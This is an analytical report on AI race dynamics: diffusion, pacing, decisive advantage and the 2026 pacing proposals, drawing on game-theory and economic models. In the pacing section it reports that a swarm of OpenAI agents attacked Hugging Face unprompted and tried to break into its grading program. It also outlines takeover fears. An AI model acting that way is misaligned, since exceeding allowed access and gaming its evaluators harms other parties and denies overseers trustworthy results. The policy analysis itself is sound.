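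Racing is dangerous in the model only because a slower pace leaves time for safety research to work. Gan assumes that a year of safety research, at the usual 5 percent of computing power, cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If the research did not reduce the danger, going slowly would only mean more months with dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. The third premise therefore depends on the empirical claim that more time for safety research makes AI safer, which is an assumption of the model.

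### What leaks do to the race

The results so far are for laboratories that keep their findings to themselves. Gan also works out the opposite extreme, in which each laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about building stronger models. Extra research by one laboratory then moves all three forward equally, so it does not improve that laboratory's chance of winning the prize. It also brings the shared arrival date forward and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. Each laboratory therefore weighs the whole danger against the whole gain in time, as a common rule would, and slows to the common-rule pace without being ordered to.

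This is the best formal support for the idea that diffusion favours cooperation, but it depends on diffusion being instant and complete. Gan lists three ways in which real releases differ from the model. They come with a delay, which gives the publisher a temporary head start. Laboratories keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Britain's AI Security Institute found lags of four to seven months in hacking capabilities, and much of today's diffusion happens through copying that the leader tries to prevent.

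Even partial leaks can weaken the incentive to race. Suppose copying wipes out half of every head start. The contest formula depends only on κ times the months of lead, so halving the lead has the same effect on the contest as halving κ. The table compares that case with Gan's main scenario and with a contest twice as sensitive. The chances of winning are calculated from the formula, and the other rows are Gan's results.

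| | Half of every head start leaks | Nothing leaks | Nothing leaks, contest twice as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize, 1 month ahead | 34% | 35% | 37% |
| Chance of the prize, 6 months ahead | 39% | 44% | 55% |
| Chance of the prize, 12 months ahead | 44% | 55% | 75% |
| Computing power spent on research | 8% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 29 months | 18 months | 15 months |
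| Chance of catastrophe | 49% | 75% | 81% |

If half of a lead leaks, the race is much slower and somewhat safer, but the 49 percent risk is still eight times the risk under a common rule. This comparison is rough because it leaves out that copied research also speeds up rivals, which adds to the danger the leader has to consider and should slow the leader a little further.

### Why close rivals may race harder

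Diffusion also brings more competitors to the frontier and keeps them closer together. In Gan's model, adding laboratories raises the hurdle, because each newcomer is another rival from whom to take the prize. Two laboratories race at 11 percent research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five race at 95 percent research, with an 81 percent chance. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, instead of the industry's total staying the same, each may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises with every laboratory from one to five.

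*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of how competition erodes safety. Each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of arriving first weakens its reason to be careful. Because developers choose only once, the model cannot show how a leader responds when a rival catches up.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other, each advancing until it decides to stop for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, rises with the more advanced firm's technology, and a firm stops once the hazard exceeds its expected profit growth. In one example, better technology alone adds 0.3 to a firm's rate of profit growth, and the firm also gains in proportion to its rival's remaining market share. When the firms are level, that share is one half and the total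 is 0.8, so both continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. A firm whose rival never advanced has little market share left to win and stops when the hazard reaches about 0.43. Diffusion that kept the firms level would therefore remove the leader's reason to stop at a lower hazard.

Whether leaks weaken or intensify a race depends mostly on how steeply the payoff rises with a laboratory's lead. Gan's formula can illustrate this with a laboratory that would be a year ahead if nobody copied it.

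- At Gan's κ of 0.075, one more month of effort adds 1.8 percentage points to its chance of the prize. If copying halves every head start, the extra month adds 0.9 points, so the laboratory has half as much reason to hurry.
- If κ is 0.5, so that each month multiplies the odds by 1.65, the laboratory is already 99.5 percent sure of the prize and an extra month adds 0.2 points. If copying halves every head start, its chance drops to 91 percent and the extra month adds 1.9 points, nearly ten times as much.

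In the steep contest, the leader would still have a stronger reason to hurry even if copying wiped out nine-tenths of every head start. Only nearly complete diffusion would weaken that reason. Leaks therefore help where the losers can live with the result, as in a market that several companies share, but do harm where even a slight lead would bring a decisive advantage.

### Whether people race harder when they fall behind

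The neck-and-neck effect assumes that firms act rationally. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They note that earlier work on ordinary markets found an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation, in which competition stimulates innovation under some conditions and reduces it under others. In their experiment, 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

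Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent. They still chose it 56 percent of the time at both higher levels, though a winner who always played Unsafe at the 90 percent level had only a one in ten chance of keeping the winnings.

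Both predictions registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their appetite for risk in a separate gamble did not predict how they played. The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis and is not strong. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

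The clearer result is that players tended to imitate their opponents, with about twice the odds of choosing Unsafe when the opponent had just chosen it. The experiment therefore gives more reason to fear rivals' recklessness than to fear falling behind. It cannot test whether competition itself makes people careless, because every player had a rival. It also provides little evidence about shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the winner.

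### When rivals can hold back together

If each side copies the other's recklessness, it may also copy restraint. Whether restraint can last depends on the rivals' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced, so a promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement. In a milder case, each side would gladly keep to a slow pace as long as the other did, and the difficulty is getting both to slow down in the first place.

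Company leaders' statements do not settle which problem they face, because leaders in either kind of game could say the same things. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if all his competitors did too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange as their starting point.

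*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the same two economists, works out when each kind of game arises. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero up to a top speed. Safety improves at a fixed speed below that top speed. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α (alpha) and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β (beta).

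A firm that develops at top speed, set at 1, instead of the speed g that keeps pace with safety gains an extra 1 − g of capability in each unit of time. Each unit of capability adds α to the firm's profits and takes β from its rival's. If both firms race, the growth of each one's profits therefore rises by (1 − g)(α − β), while a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two amounts. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the amounts are 0.5 and 1.

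- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. Pacing cannot last, because each firm would gain by breaking away.
- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- If the hazard is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a firm gains by easing off for a while even when its rival never does.

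The middle case is the milder problem. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms are each worth 0.40 in the model's units if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so each prefers that both pace. But if a firm with a small lead paces while its rival races, it gets 0.340 and loses its lead, so it races too. The outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. More danger, faster progress on safety and more patience all favour pacing.

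The result qualifies the third premise. If the danger is great, rational firms that see it have reason to slow down, and they can end a race that neither wants if they come to trust each other. But firms that face little danger themselves race regardless of what they say, even if people outside the firms suffer much greater harm. The paper assumes that the firms care only about their own lost profits.

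### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Firms in that model can see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that learn about a rival's AI model only when the rival deploys it. A firm can then build a lead by racing in secret during this delay. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it cannot go faster than top speed, so it never catches up.

Pacing still holds with any delay if the danger is high enough, and never holds if the danger is low enough. In between, it holds only if the delay is short, and the longest workable delay shrinks quickly as the danger falls. Under the paper's formula, with the same values as before and a constant hazard, pacing holds with a delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. These units can't be converted to months. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies hold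 back their best models for about two months, which would make it harder for rivals to trust a promise to slow down. The paper suggests letting an outside evaluator track models before release, which would shorten the delay.

More openness does not always help when firms doubt each other's intentions. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. If it gets quick news of what the rival does, it loses little by racing on until it has proof that the rival has stopped, so two firms that had planned to stop on the same date may both carry on. With even faster news, one firm can safely stop first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

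Neither of these models includes diffusion between firms. In both, a firm's capability grows only through its own development, so a firm that cheats keeps its lead unless its rival can develop faster. If the rival could copy what the cheater had built, the lead would shrink once the cheating was discovered, and the cheater would gain less. Diffusion should therefore make it easier for rivals to hold back together when the reward for being ahead builds up slowly, as profits do. It would not help if the cheater needed only a few weeks' lead to do something its rival could not undo by catching up.

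## When a lead of a few months could be decisive

Short leads in AI could still be worth racing for if a few months were enough to gain a decisive advantage. The leader's AI might speed up AI research so much that rivals fall further behind. The leader might use a military or hacking advantage before anyone could respond, or its companies might establish themselves so firmly in markets and technical standards that latecomers could not dislodge them.

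### What makes a lead decisive

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage great enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes a weaker, purely economic version. Even a small lead can be decisive in this sense if it reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. An ordinary lead, even a large one, fades as rivals invest and imitate.

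A country with this economic advantage could still be unable to dominate a poorer rival that has nuclear weapons. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military or political control.

### When a lead reinforces itself

Sytsma models two economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how many chips and data centres they have. The model assumes AI can do any work that people do. The follower can close these gaps by copying technology, adopting AI and building data centres. But the gaps can also reinforce one another, because wider use produces experience that improves the technology, better technology spreads further, and higher income pays for more chips.

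When chips are plentiful, the lead grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz.

- β (beta) is how strongly wider use improves the technology.
- ρ (rho) is how strongly better technology widens its use.
- λx and λz (lambda) are the yearly rates at which the technology gap and the gap in use change on their own. A negative rate means that the gap closes. At −0.14, half of it disappears in about five years.

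When chips are scarce, nobody can use more AI than their chips can run, and the lead grows if β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). Here λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own, and μ is how strongly higher income speeds up building chips and data centres.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and all three λ rates are −0.15. With plentiful chips the lead grows, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce chips, the result depends on μ. Sytsma's calibration equates a μ of 0.05 with putting about 5 percent of national income into AI infrastructure, and a μ of 0.1 with a wartime effort of 10 percent. At 0.05 the lead fades, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. At 0.1 it grows, because 0.02 is more than 0.0075. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back until it spends enough to escape the shortage, after which its hardware becomes an obstacle for the follower.

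A positive λx means that better AI helps to build still better AI and the technology gap widens by itself. In that case, both conditions hold for every value that Sytsma considers.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each one, the leader gets an initial push that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The table shows the results after 20 years, averaged over economies where investment responds quickly and economies where it responds slowly.

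| Length of the initial push | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A push eight times as long made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In this model, a few extra months matter much less than whether being ahead helps the leader get further ahead.

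The percentages are not forecasts, and the high overall share is largely a result of the range Sytsma chose for λx. The simulations draw λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of them assume self-reinforcing technology from the start. Nearly four-fifths of those ended in hundredfold dominance, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. Some of the growing leads were also modest. Leaders that stayed below the hundredfold mark were on average only 30 percent richer than their followers after 20 years.

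The range may also understate diffusion. Sytsma bases its negative end on how fast ordinary research loses its value, about 15 percent a year, but Chinese companies have typically matched a given American model in about seven months.

Even with self-reinforcing technology, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower. But a follower cannot safely wait that long. Sytsma tested strong measures that restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its progress, starting once the leader is five times as rich. They kept the leader from becoming 100 times as rich in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on whether AI is starting to improve itself.

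### What acceleration does to a six-month lag

The gap in capability between a leader and a follower can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If it makes sense to say that capability doubles, and it keeps doubling, a follower that stays exactly six months behind falls further behind in absolute terms.

- If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's.
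- If it doubles every four months, the leader's AI is about 2.8 times as capable.
- If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable.

If the follower speeds up too, the gap in capability grows only while progress is accelerating. If the doubling time settles at four months and the follower reaches that pace six months after the leader, the leader stays 2.8 times as capable. If the follower could not speed up, and still doubled its capability every twelve months while the leader doubled every four, then after a year the leader would be 5.7 times as capable and the lag would have grown from six months to ten.

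Anthropic expects computing power to separate the two sides in this way, because having more chips will give a larger research advantage as AI systems do more of the research themselves. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how much research AI can do per chip from the share of research tasks it can do at all. The paper rejects the idea that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. By the same reasoning, a country with many more chips gains little from running more copies of an AI that cannot do the hardest parts of the work.

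### Evidence that research is speeding up

The best evidence on acceleration so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to confidential research and unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the company's benchmark results have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure uncertain. It found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, but it also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.9 times, a lag of seven months covers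 as much progress as thirteen months did before.

OpenAI's own figures also show AI doing more of the work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models (25 percent). The company says people are still central to the research.

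Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Naam (2026) made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from February, calls the evidence mixed and notes that learning whether a new algorithm improves a model takes a long time. It also cites forecasters who saw an 18 percent chance of six years' progress in two years if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) within a year.

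Sytsma's model gives a rough idea of what METR's figure would mean for a lead. Sytsma's upper limit of 0.5 for λx is based on the assumptions that automation makes software progress four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives diffusion as a lasting gap. Replacing the 4 with METR's 1.9 gives a λx of about 0.16, so the technology gap would double on its own in a little over four years instead of about 17 months.

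That quarter is an assumption, and if followers could copy the whole speed-up, λx would not be positive. METR studied one company and did not measure whether its rivals were falling behind. Followers can also use the leader's AI to speed up their own work. Anthropic says that Chinese companies use American models as research tools, so some of the speed-up spreads with the products.

### Using an advantage before rivals respond

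Some capabilities are most useful in the weeks when only one side has them. Anthropic claims that governments can field new capabilities within weeks, including autonomous targeting, the discovery of software flaws and the coordination of drone swarms. This is most plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment. It is less plausible for drone swarms, because factories have to build the drones and soldiers have to learn to fight with them.

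An advantage like this is decisive only if its effects last after it ends. An intruder who got into a power company's network in those weeks might still be there after the company's defenders had an equally good model. Defenders can also make lasting gains. Anthropic says Firefox's makers used early access to its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those repairs will remain after Anthropic's lead ends, but they protect Firefox's users in China as well as in America.

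Winning a lasting military advantage over a great power is much harder. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the new AI would have to bring a very rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual gains with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can meet the nuclear condition. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a first strike would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons on the first attempt, without a realistic test. The enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. Even a state with far greater economic and conventional military power could not safely invade a nuclear power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*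 (2026) adds that two sides with powerful offensive AI might still refrain from attacking each other if using that AI would be catastrophic.

A much stronger country often fails to defeat a weaker one. In an early 2025 LessWrong post about the AI arms race, Mateusz points to America's failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was also well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons in the 1950s but did not attack Moscow to preserve its lead. Mateusz doubts that hacking would be an easy substitute for military force. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years of preparation, much of it spent learning about the target, and China has far more technical staff than Iran to defend its systems.

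These objections are strong against the idea that a few months' lead would let one nuclear power subdue another, but weaker against Anthropic's more modest claim that whoever first has a strong hacking model could do serious damage before others caught up.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* scenarios combine all three routes. The company describes them as hypothetical and gives no probabilities.

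In the scenario Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. American companies release models in 2028 that bring a jump in capability like that of Mythos Preview, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and help to set global standards, which strengthens the lead further. Washington also gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

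In the other scenario, the United States has either left the gaps in its controls open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, thanks to distillation, chips rented abroad and the use of American AI in research. China puts its slightly weaker models to work faster, in its economy and in its armed forces, and its hackers get into more infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries with data centres that run cheaper models on older chips.

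Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Controls on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and promoting exports of American AI would help it sell abroad. Anthropic's scenarios differ mainly in whether Washington adopts these policies. None has China catching up despite the policies, or responding to a widening gap with force.

Neither scenario shows that an early lead secures markets permanently. In the second, China wins customers with worse but cheaper models, although the United States had the technology first. Anthropic concedes that a country which adopts AI faster could outweigh its rival's better models. A leader could still entrench itself through hardware if customers built their systems around its chips and data centres, but Sytsma's simulations give this only limited support. Of the 2,024 simulations in which the leader became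 100 times as rich, it did so mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, without self-reinforcing technology, in 80, and through wider use alone in two.

### Time to deploy and time to notice

Most uses of AI need more than a better AI system. Sytsma's model takes some of its values from history. Smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to set up, and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. A seven-month lead would end long before most new facilities opened. Turning it into a lasting economic position would require infrastructure already in place, or a lead that kept growing.

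Leaders might also fail to notice the critical moment. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", met when AI makes the company's overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, concluded that Anthropic had already passed it. The central estimate of 1.9, with a range from 1.3 to 3, is consistent with either view. If a company cannot tell whether it has passed its own threshold, governments will find it even harder to tell when a rival's lead has become decisive.

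Sytsma sees this as a reason to act early, because anyone who waits for proof may act too late. But the leader also has to know when to use its advantage and for what. Mateusz complains that most people who favour racing never say what the winner should do. The exception he discusses is Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that would deny its adversaries chips, gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that join. Mateusz objects that the plan works only if China cannot catch up once it loses access to those chips.

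### Why racing for a decisive lead may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make a race so dangerous that winning it would not be worth the risk.

If China believed that an American project would soon leave it unable to defend itself, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first. It might also steal the model, in which case the American lead would not last. Keeping spies out would protect the lead but give rivals more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build advanced AI, in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

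By their account, a country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would give it no reason to race, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. The remaining case is a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. A large enough lead might provide that time, but it would also frighten rivals the most.

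If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could overwhelm every army would threaten its own makers. The system would also have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of everyone else's AI, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if its makers kept control, a handful of people would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, which could destroy the democracy an American project was supposed to protect.

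Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the great powers face a trust dilemma, the milder kind of problem in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their example game, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

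That low threshold depends on the assumption that a country gains little by racing alone. A government that thought it could win safely would put the gain much higher, perhaps above 10, and would then race whatever its rival did. The argument therefore convinces only governments that believe the race is dangerous for the winner too. It also allows for policies short of a race to superintelligence, such as trying to keep a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman say a country can do without one.

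The dangers exist whether or not a decisive advantage is possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence will survive, but a government that believed otherwise could still attack. Miles Brundage adds that rivalry is already making companies cut corners on safety.

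Sarah Kreps argues, however, that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, and that a faster and more open race could reduce the risk of miscalculation. Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, but countries that expect a decisive military advantage have strong reasons for secrecy.

Mateusz considers what would happen if the decisive advantage never came. The United States might gain better weapons and a stronger negotiating position, but still be unable to impose its will on China without a terrible war. Or neither side might get ahead, leaving both with more dangerous weapons and a standoff like the Cold War. Mateusz thinks it would be a mistake for Washington to start this race, because so far he sees no evidence that China is trying to build an AI for world domination, and an American project could give China a reason to try.

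## Slowing down while ahead

A country that is ahead can use its lead without trying to make it permanent. It can develop more slowly, put the time into safety work, and speed up again before its rival catches up. How much time it gains depends on how fast the follower closes the gap once the leader slows.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Employees of AI companies called for pacing in an open letter. In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and explained why he now favoured slowing down. He saw little sense in a pause when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it now helps to build its successors. And in July, without being asked, a swarm of OpenAI's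 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. But by his own rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and the American lead is shorter than that. He therefore also wants to lengthen the lead through tighter controls on chips, model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

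1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need governments' help, because competition law restricts such agreements.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

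Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

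Rival companies responded warmly but vaguely. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's reply was three words long. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times newspaper called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

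Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An article in The New Indian Express finds a tension in the plan, which asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article cites a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints. According to the article, this ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut.

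Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a rewritten policy had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a company that pauses while level with its rivals falls behind without preventing them from building the dangerous model. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when racing is most likely to make them careless.

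### How fast a follower closes the gap

In Gan's two-country model, a follower advances in two ways at once. It makes some progress each month through its own research, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ (delta), of whatever gap remains:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end, when AI surpasses human scientists. The leader starts at 0 and the follower starts six months behind, at −0.0585. With δ at 0.106, diffusion at first adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062 a month, to the follower's capability. Its own research adds about 0.0014 a month, so diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of its progress.

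In the model, the follower catches up twelve months after the leader stops. It would take under eight months if the follower kept up its initial pace of 0.0076 a month, but the contribution from diffusion shrinks along with the gap. The table gives the equation's solution for a leader that stops at month 0.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Own research, per month | Diffusion, per month | Diffusion's share |
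|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.0231 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0106 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0% |

The follower closes three-fifths of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Its own research more than doubles over the year, because its computing power doubles every six months and better models make its researchers more productive. If its own research stayed at 0.0014 a month, catching up would take about 16 months.

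The 81 percent follows from the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so it is not a measurement. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, a twelve-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the follower is four months behind and 58 percent if it is eight months behind.

### Why a moving leader can still lose

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead only if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. Once the follower catches up, diffusion stops and the follower has only its own research to rely on.

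Suppose the follower's own research stays at 0.0014 a month and the leader slows to 0.002. The gap shrinks to about 0.0055, a tenth of the original, where diffusion offsets the leader's 0.0006 advantage in monthly research. The follower never overtakes, but if the leader then had to stop, the follower would catch up in a little over three months, compared with 16 at the start. If the leader instead slows to 0.001, below the follower's own rate, the follower passes it after about 26 months.

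In Gan's full model, where both sides' computing power grows, the leader needs to use only about 0.86 percent of its computing power for research to stay ahead indefinitely. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the speed the leader reaches when it uses 50 percent. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match the follower's speed with about 1.7 percent of that 50 percent, or roughly 0.86 percent of its total.

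Even this low minimum rules out some policies that look good when there is no foreign rival. In Gan's separate model of three competing laboratories, the best common rule had them spend only 0.06 percent on research. A leader that obeyed this rule while a foreign follower raced would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

### Limits that raise the risk for everyone

A policy can also preserve the lead while making a catastrophe more likely. Gan compares several policies for the leader while the follower races at full speed and does half as much safety research. The percentages again describe a scenario, so comparing them is more informative than looking at any one alone.

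| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Part due to the follower | Chance if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 31% | 86% |
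| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 36% | 97% |

The last two policies are a ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a set level, and restricting researchers to older models, which slows the process in which AI speeds up its own development. Without a follower, they would reduce the danger from the leader's own development from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. Once the follower is included, both make the world less safe than a full-speed race, although the leader keeps its lead.

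The ceiling and the restriction slow the leader mainly in the last three months of the takeoff period, when its models are most capable. At full speed, three-quarters of the leader's danger falls in those months. The delay gives the follower time to develop models that are nearly as capable and less safe, so two dangerous projects run at once, and for longer. An early pause or a steady limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period.

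The low figures for pauses also depend on Gan's assumption that the follower's project stops being dangerous when the leader finishes, for example because the leader intervenes to protect everyone. If the follower carries on to the end, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. With the same pause, the chance falls to 47 percent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. A leader that uses its time for safety research therefore has reason to share the results with its rival.

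Slowing diffusion makes a longer pause possible. If δ were half as large, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, would lengthen the pause by less than a month and a half and lower the chance of catastrophe to 24 percent. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

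### Two ways to slow down, and what each does to the lead

In December 2026 ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down without an agreement. It considered limits on what companies may use, such as computing power or AI that automates research, and longer delays between finishing a model and releasing it. It concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, which strengthens the case for American regulation without waiting for China.

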